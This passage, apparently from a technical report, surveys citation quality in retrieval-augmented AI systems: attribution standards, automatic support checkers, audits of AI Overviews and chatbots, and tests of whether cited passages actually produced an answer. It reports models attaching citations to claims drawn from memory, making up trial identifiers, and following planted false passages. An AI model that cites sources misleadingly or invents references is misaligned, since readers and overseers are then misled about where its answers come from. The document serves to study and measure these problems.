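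A stricter policy can also cause unnecessary refusals. In the same study, 11% of CustomGPT.ai's refusals came with citations, which suggests that the system had found usable evidence but declined to answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, also found that models with retrieval refuse questions they could answer. Further training reduced these refusals but did not necessarily make the models' confidence more accurate or improve overall accuracy.

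A check that the passages are sufficient to answer the question also can't catch an answer that looks complete but is wrong for the person asking. If the retriever returns the 60-day rule without its exception for shorter tenancies, the check would most likely accept the passages as sufficient.

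## Citations and checks that the source supports the claim

A citation such as "60 days [1]" is useful only if the cited passage supports the sentence. How safely a tenant can assume this without opening the link depends partly on how the system produces citations.

### How systems produce citations

In the basic pipeline, the generator cites a passage by writing only its number, which a program turns into a link. The generator can't invent a web address, and the program can reject a [9] if there are only five passages. This guarantees that the source exists and that the generator received it, but not that it supports the sentence. If a model writes out the whole reference, the source may not even exist. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on unsolved biomedical research questions, the model GLM-5.1 made up clinical trial identifiers.

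Other systems add citations after the answer is complete. A program takes each sentence, finds the stored passage that most resembles it, and cites that passage. The source exists, but it may not support the sentence. For example, the program could cite a passage about 30 days' notice for a sentence that says 60 days. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) adds that such a citation can't reflect how the model arrived at its answer, because the program looks for the source only afterwards.

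Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) compared two approaches in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. An early version of ChatGPT either read passages and cited them as it wrote, or answered from memory and had citations attached afterwards. On one set of factual questions, the answers from memory contained 38.3% of the expected facts, compared with 40.4% for answers written from passages. But the citations attached afterwards fully supported only 26.7% of sentences, compared with 73.6% when the model read the passages and wrote the citations itself. The answers from memory were often correct but worded unlike any passage, which made it hard to find a match. Part of the gap may therefore come from writing the answers without passages, rather than from adding the citations afterwards.

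An interface can also tie each claim to a quotation from the source. Abolghasemi (2026) reports in a doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, that Menick and co-authors trained a model in 2022 to support its answers with verified quotations. Links in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, can similarly include a piece of the source's text that identifies the intended passage, as Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) describe in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*.

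A program can check a quotation by searching the stored document for the exact words, ignoring differences such as line breaks. This string comparison needs no judgement, and anyone can repeat it. If the generator changed "30 days" to "60 days" in a quotation, the quotation would fail the check. But a quotation of the 60-day rule would pass even if it left out the one-year condition, which the tenant would see only if the interface also displayed the surrounding lines.

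### What it means for a source to support a sentence

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement s is attributable to a set of source texts P if an ordinary listener would agree with "According to P, s". The listener interprets s as of a particular time, because the meaning of a statement such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on when it is made.

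To judge whether a source supports a statement, a rater must know what the statement means in the conversation. In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". The rater first expands this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A source that gives his birth date as February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968 supports the statement without mentioning his age. Raters may disagree about how much arithmetic and background knowledge they can use in such cases.

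For the tenant of eight months, the answer "60 days" is a claim about her own tenancy. The passage with the 60-day rule supports this claim if read alone, but the whole guide contradicts it. An answer can therefore be attributable to the cited passage but not to the whole document.

By design, AIS does not measure truth or source quality, which need separate checks. The statement "The notice period is 30 days" is attributable to the outdated guide, and a false claim is attributable to a planted passage that makes it. Source quality also varies in deployed systems. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cites a study in which 71 to 86% of the sources that AI assistants cited were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic.

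### Citation recall and precision

Gao and colleagues turned this standard into two scores for their benchmark, ALCE. Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the passages P support the sentence s, and 0 otherwise. Let C be the set of passages cited for s.

- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences that their citations support. A sentence scores 1 if C contains at least one passage and φ(C, s) = 1. Otherwise it scores 0.
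- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that are useful. A citation c scores 0 if its sentence scores 0. It also scores 0 if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1, which means that c doesn't support the sentence by itself and the other citations support it without c. In all other cases it scores 1.

Suppose the assistant gives this three-sentence answer:

| Sentence | What the cited passages contain | Sentence score | Citation scores |
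|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord must give 60 days' notice, in writing [1][2]. | [1] the 60-day rule; [2] the requirement for written notice | 1 | [1]: 1, [2]: 1 |
| The 60-day period applies only to tenancies of more than a year [3][4]. | [3] the period and this condition; [4] rules on deposits | 1 | [3]: 1, [4]: 0 |
| A tenant can ask the office to review the notice. | no citation | 0 | none |

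Recall is 2/3, or 67%, because the third sentence has no citation. Precision is 3/4, or 75%, because [4] is unnecessary. The two passages cited in the first sentence each support a different half of it, so both count as useful. The third sentence may well be true, but the tenant has no source to check it against.

These scores give a sentence no credit if its citations support only part of it. If passage [2] didn't mention written notice, the first sentence and [1] would both score 0, even though [1] correctly supports the 60 days. One remedy is to split sentences into separate claims before scoring them, as a later method called ALiiCE does, according to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025).

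A system can get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top retrieved passage and citing it. ALCE therefore also measures fluency and correctness, and copied passages do badly on one or the other.

### Checking support automatically

Having people judge whether a passage supports a sentence is slow and expensive, so ALCE uses natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis. Here the premise is the cited text and the hypothesis is the sentence from the answer. Gao and colleagues used TRUE, an NLI model with 11 billion parameters, as the function φ.

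The model used to check citations agreed with human raters on 85.1% of judgements for recall and 77.6% of those for precision. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. Averages over many sentences were much closer. For ChatGPT's answers to one set of questions, citation recall was 74.7% according to the human raters and 75.3% according to the model, evidently because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The check is therefore better suited to comparing systems than to judging a single sentence.

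Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 sentences, of which 900 are properly supported, and a checker is right 85% of the time for both supported and unsupported sentences. It would flag 85 of the 100 unsupported sentences but also 135 of the supported ones, so most of its warnings would be false. Deleting every flagged sentence would reduce the share of unsupported sentences from 10% to about 2%, but would also remove 135 supported ones.

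Operators can also use the checker to choose between answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one that the NLI model scored highest for citation recall. On one set of questions, this raised recall from 75.3% to 83.9% as measured by the NLI model, but only from 74.7% to 79.3% as judged by people. About half of the apparent gain came from selecting answers that the checker overrated. On another set, most of the gain was real. An operator who selects answers this way needs a different checker, or people, to measure the result.

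Large language models now do much of this work. Xu and colleagues used Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning to check claims in AI Overviews, and human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. Xu and colleagues estimated the model's accuracy at 95.6% after weighting for how common each type of verdict was. However, the annotators judged each claim against the references the model had matched to it, so they could have missed evidence in other references.

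The choice of judge can still change a result considerably. In *OpenBioRQ*, one language model found that 15.9% of the citations to real sources pointed to the wrong paper, while another found 10.6%. Neither NLI nor a language model used as a judge can detect post-rationalisation, in which the generator produces a claim from its training and then attaches a source that supports it.

### Audits of deployed products

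Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people judge answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat to 1,450 queries each in early 2023. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. Products whose answers seemed more useful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because text copied from a source matches it but may not answer the question. These figures are now mainly of historical interest.

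Two 2026 audits of Google's AI Overviews reached very different results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) is one of them.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55,393 trending searches | 3,611 health questions |
| Date | March and April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Overviews returned | 7,583 | 3,481 |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi, a classifier |
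| Items checked | 98,020 claims | 12,175 cited statements |
| Supported | 89.0% | 47.1% (56.7% after correction) |

The correction is needed because HallOumi was stricter than human coders. The two disagreed on 19 of 100 sampled statements, and in 16 of those cases the coders thought the source did support the statement. The corrected figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 45.3% to 68.6%.

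The two studies also define support differently. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the pages that the overview cited, so a claim counted as supported even if the evidence was on a page other than the one linked beside it. Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement only against the pages cited for it, which is closer to what a reader does when clicking the link beside a sentence. The questions in the Agnoli study were also harder, averaging 44 words, and support fell somewhat as questions became more complex. Neither study separates the effects of these differences from the effect of using different checkers, so neither percentage is a general error rate for AI Overviews.

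Most of the failures Xu and colleagues found were claims that did not appear in the cited pages. These made up 7.0% of all claims, while the sources contradicted a further 2.7% and disagreed with each other on 1.4%. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although its sources described a flyby. In the health audit, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

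Agnoli and colleagues also counted 4,996 factual statements without a citation. Under ALCE's definition of citation recall, these are failures. Including them lowers the corrected estimate from 57% to about 40% of the factual statements whose status the study could determine.

Even when a small share of claims lack support, many answers can contain at least one unsupported claim. The overviews in Xu's study averaged 13 claims. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, about 78% of overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim. The true share is probably lower because unsupported claims are likely to cluster in the same answers.

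Journalists assessed whole answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Staff at 22 media organisations in 18 countries put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the EBU and BBC, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had a significant problem with sourcing. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the others. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that a Polish research organisation presented a repeat of the study in January 2026, with similar results.

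In medicine and biomedicine also, a working link to a real paper is weak evidence that the paper supports the claim. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of several language models with web access, which found that 50 to 90% of statements lacked full support from their sources. *OpenBioRQ* checked 4,649 citations that three models made to real sources. According to the stricter of the two judges, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper.

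Good citations don't necessarily indicate a good answer. Agnoli and colleagues had a language model grade each overview against criteria that physicians had written for that question. The grades for accuracy and completeness had almost no correlation with the share of supported statements, and overviews without citations scored 40.4%, compared with 39.2% for the rest. The model that wrote the overviews may answer mostly from its weights, or the cited pages may be incomplete or out of date, so that even an accurate summary of them would score badly. The study can't distinguish between the two.

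An office that builds its own assistant also can't assume that an audit of a consumer product applies to that assistant. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health queries, compared consumer products with models that developers can access through a programming interface. gpt-5.4-mini searched the web for only 50.3% of requests and gave substantial answers with no citations to the rest. It cited 21 different websites in English, whereas the ChatGPT product cited 641. The study left most search settings at their defaults, so a developer could probably make the model search more often by requiring it.

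### How often readers open the sources

Citations let readers catch these errors, but only if they open the links. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey found that 4% of respondents in 27 markets always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% includes people who don't use chatbots for news, and only about 10% of people worldwide use them for news every week, so the share among actual users could be much higher. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

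Both figures depend on people describing their own habits accurately. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. This is better evidence of behaviour, but it doesn't show how many people opened the links inside the overviews.

Citations may also increase trust among people who never open them. Agnoli and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yifan Ding and co-authors, who found that people trust a language model's answers more when the answers include citations. Wallat and colleagues cite research in which even misleading explanations increased trust. An unsupported citation could therefore do more harm than no citation. The office could print the quoted rule and the lines around it directly below the answer, so that the tenant can check the citation without opening anything.

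### Author labels that change what models cite

The generator's choice of source can depend on more than the passage's content. Abolghasemi gave three language models questions together with retrieved passages, only one of which contained the answer. Each passage had a label attributing it to a human or a language model. In one version of the test, all the passages were the original human-written texts, and only the labels changed. The table shows results for 500 questions from Natural Questions. In each cell, the first number is for trials where the passage with the answer had a human label and the others had language-model labels. The second is for trials with the labels reversed.

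| Model | Cited the passage with the answer (%) | Gave the correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77.2 / 71.8 | 78.0 / 77.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6 / 69.6 | 80.8 / 78.4 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 74.0 / 70.6 | 78.4 / 79.4 |

All three models cited the right passage more often when it had the human label, even though the text was the same. The accuracy of the answers changed much less, and for GPT-4 it fell slightly. The effect on citations also appeared when a language model had rewritten the passages, and when invented personal names replaced the word "Human".

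These models are old, and newer ones may respond differently to such labels. If they respond the same way, a website owner could get more citations by adding an author's name to generated text. Before passing author names to the generator, the housing office could run the same questions with the names swapped and check whether the citations change.

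## Testing whether the cited source produced the answer

A tenant who reads "60 days [1]" in an answer can open the link and find the 60-day rule, but still can't tell whether the number came from that passage or from the model's training. To find out, researchers either change the text given to the model and see whether the answer changes, or examine the model's internal activity.

### Correct and faithful citations

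Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the claim, and the document causally influenced the claim. A citation that meets only the first two conditions is correct but not faithful. Post-rationalised citations are an example, because the claim came from the model's parametric memory.

The definition suggests two tests. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the claim should change too, unless the model falls back on other evidence or on its memory. If someone adds an irrelevant document, the model shouldn't start citing it for the same claim. Wallat and colleagues ran the second test.

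Wallat and colleagues used Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. One question was who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two of the five documents in its prompt. They then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, included that text in the prompt, and asked again. The model gave the same answer and this time also cited the Nixon text.

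They counted only the cases where the original statement reappeared in the new answer, which were 63 to 70% of the total. In these cases, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. As a check, they gave the model only the altered document, and it reproduced the statement in 14 to 21% of cases. With only the originally cited documents, it did so in roughly 30 to 40%. This suggests that the altered documents mostly lacked the needed information, though the difference is smaller than one would hope.

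The paper's summary reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is a percentage of trials designed to provoke bad citations from one model, Command-R+, so it is weak evidence about citations in ordinary use. The experiment also doesn't show that the answers came from memory. The original documents were usually still in the prompt, so the model may have read the name there and then cited every document that contained it. The experiment is better evidence that Command-R+ often chooses its citations by matching words.

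### Changing a value and asking again

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran the other test in *Cited but Unused* by adapting entity substitution from names to numbers. The test would work as follows for the housing office.

1. Ask the question and get an answer, such as "60 days [1]".
2. Check that the number 60 appears in both the answer and the passages, but not in the question.
3. Replace 60 with a false value, such as 45, everywhere in the passages and their titles.
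4. Ask the same question again with the edited passages.
5. If the new answer is "45 days", count the claim as coming from the passages. If it is still "60 days", count it as coming from memory.

Abbas and colleagues discarded the new answer when it contained neither value, which happened in 19 to 24% of cases. They used 800 factual questions from the ASQA dataset, with five passages per question. The table shows the results for six open models.

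| Model | Parameters (billions) | Claims with a clear result | From memory (%) | Memory-based claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 498 | 1.2 | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 417 | 6.5 | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 456 | 8.3 | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 426 | 8.2 | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 420 | 13.3 | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 446 | 15.7 | 66 of 70 |

In the four larger models, 89 to 100% of the memory-based claims had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. In one case, the edited passages gave 1866 as a date for the Seljuk Empire. The 7-billion-parameter model answered that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages. A reader could catch this mismatch, but the same answer and citation would have looked correct with the original passages.

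Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, but size isn't the only factor, since Llama did so almost twice as often as the Qwen model of similar size. Extending the trend to today's leading models would be risky, because GPT-5.5 nearly always adopted a false sentence placed before the question in Jeripity Venkata's tests. The method also works only when a number appears in both the answer and the passages, so it can't test a claim such as "A tenant can ask the office to review the notice."

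### What the measured rate depends on

The share of claims from memory rises as the new value gets further from the true one. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, the share was 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 8.5% for the 14-billion-parameter model. At the default distance of 18 to 40 years, which produced the results above, the shares were 8.2% and 13.3%. At 120 to 200 years, they were 16.3% and 17.6%.

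A model that rejects an impossible date is behaving sensibly. It may have taken the original date from the passage and fallen back on memory only when the edited passage looked wrong, but the test would still count that claim as coming from memory. Abbas and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring resistance to contradicting evidence. Small edits reduce this problem but don't remove it.

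The rate for the 7-billion-parameter model also rose with the number of example answers in the prompt, from 5.4% with none to 8.2% with two and 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

An earlier version of the test had a more serious flaw, because it changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might then give 2029 as the year of the games. A model that answered 2016 could have read the year in the title, but the test counted the answer as memory. Abbas and colleagues found the flaw when human raters disagreed with 18 of 97 automatic labels, 15 of them for this reason. Correcting it lowered the rate of answers counted as memory from 18.7% to 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. Older studies that replaced names in passages but not in their titles may have the same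 flaw.

The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model sometimes flagged the edited value as suspect. Asked when the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* aired, it answered 2029, as the edited passages did, but added that the dates looked unusually high and might be wrong. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, it repeated the edited value, gave the value from its training and disputed the source. Llama did this five times and the 7-billion Qwen model once. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the 14-billion model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

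Three people who had not worked on the study then judged 120 of that model's answers. Their majority verdict matched the automatic label for 83% of them. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the test had labeled the answer as coming from the passages, but the raters thought it came from memory. Most of these answers repeated the edited value while objecting to it, so they don't clearly belong in either category.

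### Support checks and wrong numbers

Abbas and colleagues then tried to identify the memory-based claims without having to change the passages and ask again. They compared detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random memory-based claim a higher score than a random passage-based one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A support check using an NLI model averaged 0.51 across the six models, and three other NLI models did little better.

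Abbas and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This explains ordinary use well, but it doesn't fit their experiment, where the NLI model read the edited passages. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of the 35 memory-based claims cited a passage containing the claimed number, whereas 96.5% of the passage-based claims with citations did. Searching the cited passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the NLI model gave the memory-based claims a higher average support score (0.329) than the passage-based claims (0.214).

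The chance-level result therefore shows that these NLI models are bad at detecting a wrong number. A better NLI model would have done well in this test but would not do well in ordinary use, because the real guide supports "60 days" whether or not the answering model got the number from it.

### Removing passages

Context attribution methods estimate how much each part of the prompt contributed to an answer. The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one passage and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and co-authors introduced in 2024, removes many random combinations of passages or sentences. It then fits a simple model that gives each passage or sentence a weight, with most weights at or near zero.

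Leave-one-out averaged an AUROC of about 0.61 in tests by Abbas and colleagues. They ran ContextCite on one model, with 64 random combinations per claim, and it scored 0.507, which was indistinguishable from guessing.

Retrieved passages often repeat each other. If two of them contain the 60-day rule, removing one changes little because the other is still in the prompt. ContextCite should handle this better, because some of the combinations of passages it tests leave out both. Even then, the answer's probability may hardly fall if the model also learned the rule in training, and that doesn't prove that the model didn't use the passages when it had them. A passage can also make an answer more probable even though the model would have given the same answer without it.

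### Comparing predictions with and without the passages

The best detectors compared the model's predictions at the exact token where the disputed value appears, once with the passages and once without them. One version uses the probability of the value:

difference = log P(value | question, passages) − log P(value | question)

The probabilities of a value with and without the passages both depend on the part of the answer before it. Suppose the model gives "60" a probability of 0.95 with the passages and 0.85 without them. The difference in natural log probability is only 0.11, which suggests that the model had already learned the rule in training. If the probability without the passages is 0.05 instead, the difference is 2.94, and the number probably came from the passages.

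The version that Abbas and colleagues recommend looks at entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They compared ten methods in all, including these:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in entropy at the disputed token | 0.79 |
| Contrast over the whole answer or sentence (ConSens) | 0.70 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.61 |
| NLI support check | 0.51 |

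Measuring at a single token helps because most words in a sentence aren't in dispute, and averaging over them dilutes the difference. Measurements taken only with the passages present were no better than chance for five of the six models. Once the passage is in the prompt, the model assigns the number a high probability whether or not it could have produced it without the passage.

The average AUROC of 0.79 slightly overstates the method's performance. The highest score, 0.88, comes from the smallest model, which had only six memory-based claims. Llama, which had the most, scored 0.70. The detector was also given the number to examine in each answer. When it had to check every number in the 7-billion Qwen model's answers, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The method needs only two passes through the model per answer, but the operator needs token probabilities that many commercial services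 don't provide.

### What the model knew and what it used

A more basic problem is that a model can take a fact from the passage even when it could have produced that fact without it. Abbas and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model each question without passages to see which values it could produce on its own.

| Could the model give the value without passages? | Claims | From memory | Share |
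|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 220 | 29 | 13.2% |
| No | 205 | 6 | 2.9% |

The model was more than four times as likely to answer from memory when it could produce the value from the question alone. But it still followed the edited passage in 191 of those 220 cases, so a detector that flagged all of them would be wrong in 87% of its warnings. The token comparison was also weak in these cases, with an AUROC of only 0.65. The six memory-based claims in the other row are odd because the model couldn't produce those dates from the question alone, though the rest of the passage may have helped it recall them.

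### When a warning is worth showing

Wallat and colleagues suggest that a system could list "model memory" as the source when a claim didn't come from a document. To do this, it would need a detector that is right often enough. Let p be the precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. Let the harm of a false warning be 1, and let the harm of presenting a memory-based claim as coming from a source be c. A correct warning prevents a harm of c, and a false one causes a harm of 1. The average benefit per warning is

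p · c − (1 − p) = p · (1 + c) − 1

which is positive only if p > 1 / (1 + c). If both errors are equally harmful, c is 1, and more than half of the warnings must be correct. If a missed claim is three times as harmful as a false warning, the threshold is 25%, and if it is five times as harmful, about 17%.

The highest precision that Abbas and colleagues measured was 45%, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Out of 100 warnings, 45 would be correct and 55 false, which gives a net loss of 10 with c at 1 and a net gain of 3 × 45 − 55 = 80 with c at 3. That model did best mainly because a fifth of the claims in its detection test came from memory, so there were more such claims to detect. For the other models, the best policy with c at 3 reduced total harm by 0 to 7%.

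The formula leaves out that the tenant will probably start to ignore warnings if most of them are false. Otherwise, a high c would seem reasonable, because a false warning only means she opens a guide that turns out to support the answer.

### How one model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to see what leads it to cite a source. They gave it each question twice, once with a relevant document in the prompt, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a similar sentence about something else. After writing "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the model tended to open a bracket for a citation when the document was relevant and to write a full stop when it was not.

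They then used activation patching, which copies the activations of one component from one run into the other and measures the effect on the output:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the logit of the opening bracket minus the logit of the full stop. Suppose this difference is 3 in the relevant run and −2 in the irrelevant one. If copying one component from the relevant run into the irrelevant one raises the difference from −2 to −1, the score is 1/5, so the component restores a fifth of the tendency to cite.

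Many components contributed to citations, but none could produce one alone. Typical middle-layer attention heads restored 10 to 30% of the tendency to cite. Citations were easier to prevent than to produce, and disrupting one head removed more than 60% of the effect.

The most informative result is that copying the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is the same in both runs. The model seems to mark the name as one that also appears in the document. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most important, though one would expect them to matter more if the model cited a document because it had found the answer there. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on matching names and can run in parallel with answering.

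The experiment may exaggerate the role of names. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so the missing name was the easiest way to recognise them. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would have been a harder test. Van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't tell whether it came from the document.

They then multiplied the outputs of the important components by a fixed number. A factor of 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the correctness of the answers. A factor of 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On questions that require several documents, amplification raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%. Developers could use this method to make citations appear where they belong, but an added citation may still be a post-rationalisation.

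### Detectors that read the model's internal state

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, May 2026) describes a detector that runs a model with and without a document and compares its hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer. The paper reports AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.95 for nine models. These scores aren't comparable with 0.79 because they measure how well the detector separated documents that were probably in the training data from those that probably weren't. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, a model may have seen a document in training and still take its answer from the copy in the prompt.

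The labels were also indirect. Wikipedia text from before March 2017 counted as seen in training, and text from after February 2018 as unseen, so the detector could have picked up other differences between older and newer articles. In October, the same researchers published a second paper with the same main title, *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), using models whose public training records show exactly which texts each had seen. This time the AUROC was about 0.51. The models and some details of the method were different, so the second result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it makes the earlier one hard to rely on.

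The October paper also tests whether hidden states predict which answer a model chooses when a passage contradicts its memory. The size of the difference between the hidden states for a contradicting passage and an agreeing one predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. ContextCite reached 0.87 on one of the question sets, compared with 0.51 in the study by Abbas and colleagues. It probably did better because each question in the October paper came with a single passage, so removing it removed all the retrieved evidence.

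These scores are high because the task is easier when the passage and the model's memory disagree. Anyone who knows both values can tell from the answer which one the model followed. Comparing the model's own scores for the two possible answers gave an AUROC of 0.99 or more. The source is harder to identify when the answer agrees with both the passage and the memory, and Yu and colleagues state that their experiments don't identify it in that case.

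Hidden states were more useful for changing the model's choice. Adding a fixed pattern to them switched 24 of 110 answers from memory to the passage in a Llama model and 20 of 100 in a Qwen model, with little effect on questions where the passage and the memory agreed. A developer can therefore make a model rely more on its passages even if they can't tell where a particular answer came from.

*FACTUM* (2026) also uses a model's internal state to detect false citations. It argues that they come from a wider breakdown in how the model's internal mechanisms work together, not simply from relying too much on memory. If so, even a perfect detector of memory use would miss some false citations.

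### Is a correct citation enough?

For a tenant who reads the cited passage, a correct citation is usually enough. If the current guide gives 60 days, she has good evidence for that number, because the guide is equally reliable whether or not the model used it. Similarly, a solicitor who remembers a rule and then looks up the statute doesn't mislead a client by citing the statute. Abbas and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that a passage can't confirm a claim it didn't produce.

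A citation can mislead when what the model memorized in training influences which passage it cites. Suppose the store still contains the 2024 guide and the retriever returns it along with the current one. A model that memorized the 30-day rule might answer "30 days" and cite the 2024 guide. The tenant opens the link and finds the 30-day rule, but she doesn't see the newer passage that contradicts it.

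To fix the answer, the office also needs to know where it came from. Deleting the 2024 guide will work if the model took the answer from the guide, but not if it learned the answer in training. Similarly, deleting a document that contains someone's personal details may not stop the model from revealing them if it learned them in training.

Provenance also matters when the office plans to change a rule and wants to know how often the assistant will still apply the old one. The test by Abbas and colleagues is more useful here than any of the detectors. It partly measures resistance to new evidence, which is a weakness in a measure of provenance but is what the office wants to predict. It also needs only the model's answers, so it works with commercial models.

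The office could copy its store and change 60 days to 90 everywhere in the copy, including in titles and any machine-written context. It could make similarly realistic changes to other rules, then ask the assistant about them all. If the assistant followed the new value in all of 50 independent questions, the true failure rate could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level, which is higher than the 4.6% that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed with small changes. To bring that upper limit below 1%, the office would need about 300 questions without a failure.

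## Replacing, updating and deleting knowledge

An office that keeps its rules in documents may want to correct one rule, replace the whole collection, delete a document, or switch to another retriever or generator. Each change requires different work and can fail in different ways.

| Operation | What the office has to rebuild | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one fact | The edited document's passages, their embeddings and any machine-written context | Another document still contains the old fact |
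| Exchange the whole store | All passages, all embeddings and the index | The retriever does badly on the new material, or the generator answers from memory |
| Delete a source | The index, and every cache or summary that drew on the source | Copies survive, or other documents reveal the same information |
| Exchange the retriever | All embeddings and the index, if the new retriever uses embeddings | Old and new embeddings get mixed |
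| Exchange the generator | Nothing in the store, but the prompt needs new tests | Instructions that worked with the old model work less well |

### The index swap of 2020

Lewis and colleagues tested replacing the whole knowledge store. They built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy, then listed 82 world leaders' positions whose holders had changed between those dates. They asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index, without training it in between. The last column of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

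| Index | Named the 2016 leader | Named the 2018 leader | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% | 26% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% | 20% |

Swapping the index changed most of the answers. With the newer index, the model still named the former leader in 12% of cases. Those names could have come from the model's memory or from the newer Wikipedia, which also mentions former leaders. With the 2016 index, the model named the later leader in only 4% of cases, perhaps because that index was written before the later leaders took office and could hardly have led the model to name them.

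BART, the generator, had probably stored few facts that could conflict with the retrieved passages. Even T5, more than 25 times its size, answered only 34.5% of Natural Questions without retrieval, compared with 44.5% for the best version of RAG. Lewis and colleagues had also trained BART to answer from retrieved passages, which may have made it rely on them more. They didn't test it on the 82 leaders without an index, so it's unclear how many it could have named.

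The experiment therefore shows that a store can supply facts the model lacks. It is weaker evidence that a store can override facts the model has learned, as it would often have to in a knowledge conflict with today's much larger models. A modern version should include a third run of each question without any index, to find which leaders the model already knows, and report the results for those leaders separately.

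### Exchanging the embedding model

The 2020 swap used the same passage encoder for both indexes. Changing the encoder is harder, because embeddings from two models aren't comparable. If one model produces 384 numbers per text and the other 768, the program can't compute a dot product, and even if the lengths match, the result is meaningless. Rotating the query and passage embeddings together leaves the rankings unchanged, but a new query encoder in effect rotates only the queries. With the query (1, 0) and the passage (0.8, 0.6), rotating only the query by 45 degrees changes the score from 0.8 to 0.99, although neither text has changed.

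*Beyond Top-K* (2026) warns that companies change their embedding services without telling customers. An index built with one version can then become incompatible with queries embedded with another, without any error message.

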